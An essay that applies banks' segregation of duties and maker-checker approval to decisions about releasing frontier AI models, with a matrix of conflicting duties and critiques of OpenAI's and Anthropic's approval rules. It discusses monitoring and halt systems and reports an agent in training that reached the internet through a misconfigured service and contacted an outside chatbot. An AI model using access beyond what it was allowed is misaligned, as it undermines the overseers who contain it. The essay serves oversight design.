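# Segregation of Duties and Dual Approval in Bank Payments as a Model for Frontier AI Release Decisions

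## How two people share a bank payment, and how an AI model reaches release

Segregation of duties means dividing the steps of a process among different people, so that nobody can both commit an error or fraud and hide it. It is part of internal control, the routines an organisation uses to keep its records accurate and protect its money. In payments, it usually involves two people. A maker creates the transaction, and a checker must approve it before it takes effect.

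Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) also make decisions that can be hard to reverse. The main one is the release decision, which is whether to let a wider group, inside or outside the company, use a model or a material change to it. How useful the banks' arrangement could be to AI developers depends on what it does in an actual payment.

### A $2 million payment, step by step

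Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $2 million for machine parts. Before anyone opens the bank's payment platform, the manufacturer's software compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived, which accountants call a three-way match. In a worked example from COSO, a standard-setting committee sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives, the software blocks any invoice that differs from the other two documents by more than a set threshold, and a payables manager investigates the blocked invoices every day.

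Once an invoice passes, a payables clerk logs in to the bank's platform and enters the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. The clerk is the maker, and no money has moved yet. Elif Kayhan, a fraud-risk executive at Citi, explains in *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2024) that Citi's platforms then send the request to a pool of checkers whom the customer has chosen in advance, and one of them verifies it on a separate device and releases it. She advises customers to name at least three approvers, since people fall ill and go on holiday.

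The finance manager is the checker, who compares the account number and amount with the invoice and looks for anything unusual. New bank details for an existing supplier are a classic warning sign. Citi's *Manual and Electronic Payment Security Best Practices* recommends confirming the change in a recorded call to a known contact at the supplier, using a phone number from a source independent of the request. It also recommends that a second or even a third person verify the details of significant manual transfers.

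After the approval, the bank sends the money. Large dollar payments in the United States mostly travel over networks such as the Federal Reserve's Fedwire Funds Service, which settles each payment individually. *Wire Transfers* (2025), a manual for bank examiners from the FDIC, the US agency that insures deposits, describes Fedwire settlement as immediate, final and irrevocable. If the account number was wrong, the manufacturer can only ask for its money back.

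Meanwhile the accounting software posts the payment to the ledger. The next morning, an accountant who can neither enter nor approve payments compares the ledger with the bank statement. Comparing one's own records with records that someone else keeps independently is called reconciliation. The check depends on that independence, and FDIC examiners ask whether the bank reconciles against reports or logs from a different system. If the ledger shows $2 million and the statement shows $2.2 million, or the statement lists a payment that the ledger lacks, the accountant investigates.

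### The four duties and the official rules

The payment involves four duties. Authorising means consenting to it on the company's behalf, and executing means preparing and sending it. Recording means entering it in the books, and reconciling means checking the books against an outside record.

Someone who held all four duties could invent a supplier, approve its invoice, send the money, record the cost as machine parts and then check the payment off against the bank statement. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office's *Segregation of duties* lists fake vendors and concealment among the possible results of letting one employee perform functions that should be separated. If another employee authorises payments, the thief needs that person's approval. An employee who separately reconciles the accounts will find a payment that is missing from the ledger or recorded at the wrong amount.

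But reconciling won't catch a payment to an invented supplier if the payment was recorded faithfully, because the ledger and the statement will match. Catching it takes an earlier control, such as the three-way match or the common rule that whoever maintains the list of suppliers may not process their invoices.

Bank supervisors have expected this kind of separation for decades. In 1998 the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, published its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations*, which it still lists as current. The framework calls for appropriate segregation of duties and for no one to be given conflicting responsibilities. It covers all of a bank's activities, but exactly how a bank should apply it depends on the nature, complexity and risks of those activities.

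Companies outside banking more often use COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). Its *Principle 10*, on choosing control activities, covers segregation of duties, which generally means giving different people responsibility for recording transactions, authorising and approving them, and handling the assets involved. In COSO's example, a manager who authorises credit sales should not also keep the records of what customers owe or handle their cash payments. One person with all those powers could create a fictitious sale that nobody would notice.

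In *Segregation of Functions* (2019), the Saudi central bank, SAMA, does not let any one person at a foreign bank's branch have unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, bind the branch, make payments and account for the transaction. This wording does not bar one person from holding two or three of these powers, or all four up to some limit.

The official lists cut the work at slightly different points:

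| Duty | In the $2 million payment | In SAMA's rule | In COSO's division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorising | The finance manager approves | Bind the branch | Authorising and approving |
| Executing | The clerk enters the payment, the bank sends it | Initiate; make payments | Handling the asset |
| Recording | The software posts it to the ledger | Account for it | Recording |
| Reconciling | The accountant compares ledger and statement | Not in the list | A separate control activity |

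The 2025 revision of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies, divides the duties differently again. It groups processing and recording together and separates them from authorising, reviewing and handling assets. That fits the example, where the clerk's entry also feeds the ledger. All the lists share the principle that no individual should control a transaction from beginning to end.

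Small organisations often cannot manage even that, and the standards allow for it. COSO gives the example of an invented optics company, Luther Optical, whose two purchasing staff can each prepare, authorise and issue orders of up to $5,000 alone. Staff outside the department provide a check instead. A receiving clerk reports unusual movements of stock, a payables clerk matches invoices to orders and receipts before paying, and a controller reviews every purchase priced more than 10% above the current average cost. Accountants call these compensating controls. SAMA suggests frequent review by senior managers for branches with few staff.

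### Segregation of duties, dual approval and dual control

Segregation of duties divides a process between employees. In an example from the Australian Commonwealth Fraud Prevention Centre's *Segregation of duties*, an employee who orders goods may not also confirm their delivery in the accounting system. Neither employee approves the other's work, but their separate jobs produce records that should agree.

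Dual approval applies to a single transaction and requires two people to consent to it. Usually these are a maker, who consents by creating the request, and a checker, who approves it. A company can also require two checkers in addition to the maker, and many would for a $2 million payment.

Dual control requires two people to perform a single act. The standard example is a bank vault with two combinations and two employees who each know only one. AI developers already have something close to this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes multi-party approval among the access controls on unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

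Banks use these terms loosely. The American bank Baker Boyer tells its customers that dual control and separation of duties differ, but it uses "dual control" for any arrangement in which two people have a say in a transaction, which is dual approval. Citi does much the same and gives maker-checker as its example of dual control.

When a bank has too few staff to separate the people who originate wires from those who approve them, FDIC examiners look for compensating controls, and their manual gives dual approval as the example. A small bank might have two wire clerks who can each enter and approve wires. Their duties are not segregated, but if every wire needs both clerks, neither can send money alone. A company can also segregate duties without requiring dual approval. Its treasurer may send payments on her own signature while one colleague keeps the books and another reconciles them. A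 theft by the treasurer would then go through, and her colleagues would have to find it afterwards.

In modern payments, all of this runs in software that identifies people only by their logins. An administrator who could also make payments might create a second user, log in under that name and approve his own request, and the log would show two names for one person. FDIC examiners therefore treat setting access rights as a separate duty. They check that administrators who add and delete users cannot make transactions, that nobody authorized to send wires has more than one set of credentials, and that former employees are no longer on the list of users.

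### Preventing and detecting, fraud and error

The finance manager's approval is a preventive control, and the accountant's reconciliation is a detective one. COSO defines a preventive control as one designed to avoid an unintended event when it would first occur, and a detective control as one designed to discover the event after the initial processing but before the process reaches its ultimate objective.

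The second half of that definition suits accounting better than wires. If the objective is a correct set of published accounts, a month-end reconciliation may still be in time. A final and irrevocable payment reaches its objective within seconds. So in payments, approval is the main protection, and reconciliation mostly limits how long a fraud lasts and how often the thief can repeat it. GAO also puts prevention ahead of detection. It wants managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and to strengthen and speed up detection in the rare cases where they cannot put the better preventive control in place.

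Either kind of control works only if somebody acts on what it shows. A checker who notices the changed account number but approves the payment anyway has prevented nothing. Controls also differ in what COSO calls precision. A purchasing manager's review of every purchase above $1 million helps cap the company's exposure, but it does not cover all transactions. It would catch the $2 million payment but miss twenty payments of $100,000.

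Dual approval protects against different problems in different ways. Kayhan names four: scams, stolen credentials, processing errors and internal fraud. Processing errors are the simplest case because nobody is trying to hide them. If a clerk swaps two digits in an account number, having a second person check the payment makes the mistake more likely to be found. How much more likely depends on how carefully that person reads.

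A clerk who commits fraud knows what the checker will look at and can prepare the paperwork to suit. The checker's attention still gives the company some protection, and so does the clerk's need for a partner. COSO points out that fraud requires collusion once at least two employees share the key responsibilities. Many people who might steal alone would presumably not risk proposing it to a colleague, and Kayhan counts this deterrence among the benefits.

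Dual approval stops some outsiders more reliably than others. A thief with one stolen password can create a payment request but needs a second login to approve it. A scammer who convinces the clerk that a supplier has changed banks is harder to catch, because the clerk honestly believes the request is genuine when it goes to the finance manager. The call to the supplier on an independently sourced number is meant to catch this kind of fraud.

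Both COSO and GAO state that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent fraud. Two employees can collude, or a senior person can set aside a control that binds everyone else, which is known as management override. Segregation makes override harder because the senior person has to go through other people, but it does not rule it out.

### How a frontier model reaches release

To train a frontier model, large clusters of computers adjust its weights over weeks or months, first so that it predicts text and other data, and then so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. During and after training, staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's framework, written partly to meet Californian and European rules, describes the tests that concern severe harm, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one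 incident. OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers. In biology and chemistry, for instance, a model reaches the second tier if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's abilities, may later reveal some that the first tests missed as prompts and tools improve, so OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

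The results determine which safeguards the model needs, such as refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that the rating required stronger safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds measures that bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. A safety case is a more demanding version of such a document, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September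 2026, presents safety cases as an aspiration because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership approves or rejects it.

Deployment follows, usually in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, often well before public release, and it carries its own risks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. In internal control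 terms, a detective control found what a preventive control had missed. OpenAI could pause access because it was running the model itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot do this, and is in roughly the same position as the manufacturer after it has sent a wire.

### Builder as maker, approver as checker

In the proposed comparison, the team that builds a model is the maker, the person or group that approves its release is the checker, and deployment is the equivalent of sending the money. The builders know the model best and have the most invested in seeing it used, much as the clerk knows the invoice and wants it dealt with. Under the banks' rule, that is a reason for someone else to approve the release.

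GAO already applies the rule to technology. It suggests that agencies separate the duties of designing, testing and implementing new computer systems, so that no individual controls every critical stage. It also expects changes to existing systems to be authorised, documented, tested and independently reviewed.

A release decision, however, is a judgement about an uncertain quantity, and in this respect it is closer to an accounting estimate than to the $2 million payment. Companies have to estimate how much of what customers owe them will never be paid, and they can't look up the answer in advance. COSO calls this kind of assessment subjective and susceptible to error, and its worked example adds layers of review. Staff who know the customers propose adjustments and must support them with analysis. An assistant controller approves the adjustments, and the controller then assesses whether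 the final estimate is reasonable, given what she knows of the industry and the customers. These reviewers need enough expertise to challenge the estimate, which is more than the finance manager needs to compare two account numbers. They also have weaker evidence than the finance manager, who has records from the supplier, the warehouse and the bank. A model's approver is in a similar position and must rely largely on evaluations.

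Banks do not let one person both create a payment and approve it. Should AI companies likewise separate the people who build a frontier model from the people who approve its release? What would they need to put in place for the second person's approval to be as effective a check as it is on a payment?

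## List the duties in a release and decide which must not be combined

### How Barings failed

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than twice the bank's capital. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the official inquiry that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarised the report for Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

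Leeson joined Barings Futures Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Barings had authorised him only to exploit price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges. Management considered this low-risk because it involved no outright bet on where prices would go. Leeson made such bets anyway, on Japanese shares and government bonds, and lost money.

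Back-office employees, who process and record trades, normally discover a trader's losses. In Singapore, Leeson both traded and ran the back office. He hid his losses in an account numbered 88888, which he kept secret from London. He also falsified reports and made false accounting entries, according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper. He combined two of the four duties in a payment, executing and recording. Without control of the records, he would have needed a colleague's help to hide the losses.

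After a review in August 1994, Barings' internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office. They told senior management that his double role was "an excessive concentration of power", according to the Institute of Internal Auditors Australia. Barings did not carry out the recommendation, and The Independent reported that high-level meetings going back to October 1994 had produced no action. The hidden losses passed £200 million by the end of 1994 and reached £827 million by the collapse. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance ministry concluded, in a report that The Independent quoted, that the group could probably have saved itself until February 1995.

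Head office in London also had evidence of the problem, because it sent the money that covered the losses. Hansard records that nobody there independently checked Leeson's requests or tried to reconcile them with any known trading position. Managers apparently believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. They also didn't ask why trading that supposedly carried almost no risk was so profitable. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that this trading at one point brought in over 60% of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business. The outside auditor in Singapore judged the controls there satisfactory.

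The Barings collapse suggests asking, for any pair of duties, whether someone who held both could do harm or make a serious mistake and hide it from colleagues. The auditors had identified the right pair six months before the collapse, but the bank still failed. One of the inquiry's five lessons for management was to fix significant weaknesses quickly once they are identified. An AI developer that lists its own conflicts therefore needs a deadline for removing each one and a person responsible for doing so.

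### Nine duties in a release

A release involves at least nine duties:

- proposing it, usually with a product plan and a date
- training the model, including later fine-tuning
- designing the evaluations
- running them, which includes choosing the version of the model, the prompts and the tools
- setting the pass mark, the result above which the model needs stronger safeguards or cannot go out
- writing the assessment that the approver will read
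- approving or refusing
- pushing the model live, so that users can reach it
- monitoring it afterwards and stopping it if necessary

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers most of this work. The company sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. A Capabilities Report contains the test results, and a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the evidence of how well they work. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports before making its recommendation.

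The framework does not specify which staff must write the two reports, and it does not bar the team that trained a model from testing it. An appendix on security includes "separation of duties" as a principle for limiting access to systems and data, and calls for several people to review and approve changes to critical infrastructure. So OpenAI explicitly applied the banks' principle to its computers, but left open whether it also applies to the evidence behind a release. This may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

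### A conflict matrix

Banks and auditors often set out incompatible duties in a grid. The grid below applies the Barings test to the nine duties. "No" means different people should hold the two duties. "Check" means one person may hold both if somebody else performs an extra check. "Yes" means combining them adds little risk.

| | Train | Design tests | Run tests | Set pass mark | Write assessment | Approve | Push live | Monitor |
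| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Train | | Check | Check | No | No | No | No | Check |
| Design tests | | | Yes | Check | Yes | No | Yes | Check |
| Run tests | | | | Check | Yes | No | Yes | Check |
| Set pass mark | | | | | Check | Check | Yes | Check |
| Write assessment | | | | | | No | Yes | Check |
| Approve | | | | | | | Check | No |
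| Push live | | | | | | | | No |

Whoever proposes a release wants it to happen, probably by a certain date. That person can also train the model, since neither duty is a check on the other, but should hold none of the other seven duties. Keeping a product manager away from the tests does very little harm, because product managers rarely have the skills to improve them.

Trainers are a harder case because they know the model best. If a developer excludes them from testing, the tests will probably be worse, and a weak test of a dangerous ability makes the model look safer than it is. So trainers can suggest and run evaluations if someone else decides the final list, software logs every run, and someone outside the team repeats a sample. The log must include failed and abandoned runs, or a trainer could try ten settings and report only the most reassuring result. Trainers should not write the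 assessment, though they can correct its facts in comments that the approver also sees. They also should not deploy the model, since they could release a later version than the one the evaluators tested.

The approver should not have designed or run the tests or written the assessment. Otherwise, nobody with the power to refuse the release would review the evidence independently. The approver also should not monitor the model after launch. An incident may mean that the approval was a mistake, which gives the approver a motive to call the incident minor.

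The approver may push the model live, as long as the developer's software blocks the release unless someone other than the approver requested it. On Citi's platforms, the checker releases the payment, which is safe because a different person had to create it.

Pushing a model live and monitoring it are the closest match to Leeson's two jobs. Someone who could both change what users receive and control the logs of those changes could make an unauthorised change and erase the record of it. Engineers who ship a model can still watch for outages, but they should not be able to edit the logs.

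Pass marks need to be fixed in writing before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a model may narrowly fail two days before launch and somebody may argue that the pass mark was always too strict. Evaluators and approvers both have a good claim to help set the marks, because evaluators are well placed to say what a score means and approvers to say how much risk the company should accept.

Most of the remaining checks concern monitoring. Evaluators can turn failures in real use into new tests. They might also play down a failure their own tests should have caught, so a second person should read the alerts. Trainers can help explain strange behaviour, but another team should control the alerts and the means of stopping the model.

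OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that the system acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a particular program.

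A way to stop a model quickly helps only if someone uses it, so whoever monitors the model should have the authority to stop it first and discuss the problem afterwards. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured service and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the job until two and a half hours after that.

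### Which events need approval

A bank's software requires approval whenever a customer creates a payment that the rules cover. An AI developer has to decide which event should trigger approval in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The first two columns below summarise the framework's examples, and the third is a proposal that follows from the conflicts above.

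| Event | In OpenAI's 2025 list | Sensible rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public launch | Every frontier model planned for external use | Full approval |
| Internal deployment | Agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them | Full approval before the model can reach real systems |
| Releasing weights | Yes, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Full approval every time |
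| New tool or fine-tuning option | Yes, on the same condition | Full approval if it gives users abilities that the tests did not cover, otherwise a second reviewer |
| Incremental update or smaller copy | Yes, if capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | Automatic tests on every version, full approval if results move |
| Changed system prompt | Not named | A second reviewer every time, full approval if it weakens a safeguard |

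Internal deployment belongs near the top of the list because it gives the model so much access. OpenAI said in November 2026 that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to staff use. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before the move, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily the company can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. Others replay records of past work in Codex, the company's coding tool, to see what the new model tends to do. For its Astra model, OpenAI made an alignment evaluation mandatory before broader internal deployment.

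Approval may have to start even earlier, during training. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company had already put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it gathered more evidence on how the models behave. A model that can break out of its training environment can do harm before anyone proposes to release it, so continuing to train such a model counts as a transaction too.

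The 2025 list has a gap. An incremental update needs approval if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. The company can discover this only by testing the update, but the framework requires the standard tests only for deployments it already covers. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, but someone has to notice the ambiguity and bring the case to the group. In practice, the person who decides that a change is too small to need approval is approving it, so that person should not be the one who wants to ship it.

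Running inexpensive automatic tests on every version would close most of the gap. The tests should compare each version with the last one that received full approval, not with the one just before it. Otherwise a developer could make twenty small improvements, none large enough to need approval, much as an employee can split a large payment into twenty small ones.

### Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. One employee can change it in a few minutes without retraining the model. In May 2025 such a change caused a scandal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

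In the early hours of 14 May, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling X users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company had also attributed an incident in February to an unauthorised modification (The Decoder, 2025).

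xAI did have a review process for prompt changes. In the statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company said that someone had circumvented it. At least one person could evidently write a change and push it live alone, whatever the written procedure required. In the matrix, this is the conflict between training a model and pushing it live, since a new prompt alters the model's behaviour much as fine-tuning does. Unlike Leeson, though, whoever changed the prompt had no control over the results. Grok was posting its answers in public, and xAI investigated and reversed the change within days.

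The company announced two main remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where anyone could examine each change, and it would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. Publishing the prompts is a detective control, and it works only if the published prompt is the one Grok uses. Requiring review is a preventive control that addresses the cause directly.

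Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new checks were adequate. In July 2025 members of Congress asked the company which checks it had actually put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Grok's instructions caused trouble again that month, this time because of a change the company itself had made. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. A second reviewer can stop a rogue employee but is much less useful against a change that the company's leaders want.

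The Grok incidents also show a limit of OpenAI's list. Its 2025 framework concerns severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that brings up a conspiracy theory in unrelated conversations falls far below that threshold. A developer that required approval only for events on the list could let one employee rewrite the system prompt at night without breaking its own rules. Prompt changes are too frequent for a full safety assessment each time, but having a second person read each change takes little time.

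### What small teams can do

A small developer needs only five people to cover the nine duties without combining any pair marked "No" or "Check" in the matrix above. One person proposes and trains, and another designs and runs the tests, writes the assessment and pushes the model live. The other three take one duty each, which are setting the pass mark, approving and monitoring.

Three people can divide the duties if they accept some extra checks. The first proposes and trains the model. The second designs and runs the tests, writes the assessment and monitors the model after launch. The third sets the pass mark, approves the release and deploys the model. Two people are too few, because proposing, approving and monitoring all conflict. A two-person team would need a third person, perhaps a director or an outside evaluator.

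Large developers may have the same problem in particular fields. A company with thousands of employees may have only a few who can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and those few may have to design the test, run it and interpret the results.

Banks handle such shortages with compensating controls, like the frequent reviews by senior managers that SAMA suggests for small branches. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office lists several ways to test whether separation works, and a small team can use them as substitutes. One is to analyse user permissions to find out who can combine duties, whatever the organisation chart shows. Another is to sample completed requests and confirm that the right people handled each one. The office also recommends checking that nobody can bypass the separation under pressure or coercion, which matters in a small company where staff work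 beside the founder.

An AI developer's analysis of permissions has to include software agents. An engineer who has one agent train a model and another run its tests holds both duties, even if the agents use separate accounts.

Compensating controls work only if someone carries them out with care, and at Barings nobody did. London's review of the funding requests could have compensated for Leeson's double role, since the managers there controlled the money and had some information about the account he used to hide the losses, but they never analysed that information.

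The other weakness is that most of these controls work after the event. A small team that discovers on Friday that Tuesday's prompt change was a mistake can restore the old prompt, but it can't take back model weights it published on Tuesday, because other people already have copies. A developer with too few staff to separate the duties can reasonably rely on later review for changes it can undo, but it should find the extra people before it releases any weights.

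## Choose who approves and what power they have

A developer can bar everyone who built or tested a model from approving its release and still have an approver who doesn't affect the decision. If the head of product picks a junior colleague to sign, sends her the reports an hour before launch and is free to ignore her answer, the head of product is still deciding alone.

### Six tests of a checker

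In the $2 million payment, the finance manager is a real check on the clerk. She did not prepare the payment, the clerk cannot appoint or dismiss her, and her pay does not depend on whether the money goes out. She knows what a genuine invoice looks like and has time to read this one. If she refuses or does nothing, the bank does not send the money. An AI developer can check whether the same six conditions hold for whoever approves a model.

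Involvement in the build is the easiest to define. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The framework is voluntary, and this passage covers assessment, which comes before approval. Its wording is still useful because it keeps people from judging their own system but doesn't exclude all developers, so an engineer who spent the year on a different model could qualify. However, "the system" should be read broadly, because a new model often reuses the data, code and training methods of the last one, and an engineer who chose those methods would be judging her own work.

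An approver's independence also depends on who appoints and removes them. On Citi's platforms, the customer chooses the pool of checkers in advance, so a clerk cannot pick a friendly one for a particular payment. Banks give chief risk officers more protection. Under the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), the board or its risk committee approves the chief risk officer's appointment and dismissal, and the bank publicly discloses a removal. An executive who wants a more agreeable risk officer therefore has to explain why to other people.

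Pay incentives are harder to remove at an AI company. A developer can keep launch dates and sales targets out of an approver's bonus, but staff often own shares, and a successful launch may make those shares more valuable. Paying the approver entirely in cash would remove most of the problem, though the salary would probably have to be higher. Rewarding refusals would bias the approver toward refusing.

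The approver must also understand the evidence. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its first year under a written safety policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). An internal report disclosed the gaps, and the company considered it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. An approver who had never run such a test would have struggled to check that conclusion. The judgements have since become harder. In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

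The same review shows why approvers need enough time. One round of evaluations finished three days after the policy's three-month interval ended, and the delay let staff improve their elicitation. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed evaluations. An approver who receives several hundred pages the evening before a launch is also rushed, and has less opportunity to fix the problem.

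Someone who passes the other five tests but can't stop a release is a good adviser. Advisers can greatly improve a decision, but the release can go ahead if they say nothing. On a payment platform, the payment can't go out until the checker approves it, so a maker in a hurry has to persuade her.

### OpenAI's advisory group and its chief executive

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the final release decision to one person, the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who also accepts any residual risk. The framework calls this person "OpenAI Leadership". Before the decision, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, conducts a review and sends this person a recommendation. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones.

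The group does best on competence. Its members come from different parts of the company and can request deeper tests or independent experts' opinions. They also approve the threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to severe harm, so they have some influence long before a launch.

The group's appointment process is weak. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so a member who argued against a popular launch would know that leadership could decline to reappoint her. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework's appendix on decision-making does not exclude people who trained the model under review or who are responsible for its commercial success. It also does not mention the members' pay or set a minimum time for review.

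The group also cannot stop a release. The appendix states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a committee that could block a launch by never finishing its review would have a veto it never had to defend. Still, the rule reverses the default in bank payments, where the money stays put until the checkers respond. The CEO can release a model even if the Safety Advisory Group never does.

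Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is an odd instruction for people who may have to recommend a long delay, though it would be sensible for an engineering team.

Staff access to the group's recommendations and board oversight make it harder for a CEO to ignore the group. OpenAI documents the group's recommendations and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information, so a CEO who rejected a warning would probably have to answer questions from staff. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or require a different course.

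The usefulness of that power depends on when the board learns of a release. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. It can do so only if it knows about the problem before launch, and the appendix does not require the company to wait for the committee's review. If a model's weights are published at launch, an objection a week later would come too late.

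The CEO is therefore the real checker under these rules, but is also responsible for revenue, hiring and the product schedule, and so has reasons to want the launch. Under the earlier conflict matrix, one person should not both propose and approve a release. At OpenAI a product manager may make the proposal, but that manager and the final approver work towards the same commercial goals.

The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 may change this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributed the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's own announcement covered isolation of research computers, monitoring and alignment, but described no change to who approves a release. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and on 28 September it was still working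 on a framework to codify its new practices. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2025 rules on approval presumably still apply. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 also refers to them for details of how it governs deployment.

One of the August changes does show that OpenAI can write a rule that defaults to stopping when in doubt, as the banks' rules do. When monitoring software reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. According to OpenAI, those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar rule for releases would keep a model inside the company until the advisory group had answered.

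### Anthropic's two approvals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, requires two executives to agree on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They are the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Internal experts first assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The two executives receive the report and these comments before they decide.

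Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can release several models in between, so approving a report is a little like approving a department's spending plan for the next quarter. The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments, which is the closest equivalent to approving a single payment. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

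If both executives must approve, either can presumably refuse, so the officer seems to have a power that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. However, the procedures do not cover disagreements between the two, and an officer who reported to the CEO might find it hard to keep refusing. The governance section does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, who the officer reports to, or whether the officer may also work on training models.

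The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Someone who both interprets a rule and approves releases under it can make a difficult approval easier by reading the rule generously. Anthropic has partly allowed for this by letting staff report violations to someone other than the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

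After the two executives approve a Risk Report, they send it with the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect board members. The directors can then see what the critics thought, but only after the executives they are supposed to oversee have made the decision.

The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The marginal risk argument is that, although AI systems such as Anthropic's may be dangerous, Anthropic's own models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems will pose anyway. A company under pressure from competitors could use this argument to justify almost any release, so it is a good place to require a second approval. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument has played a major role. If the two executives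 decide this, they also decide whether they need the board's consent.

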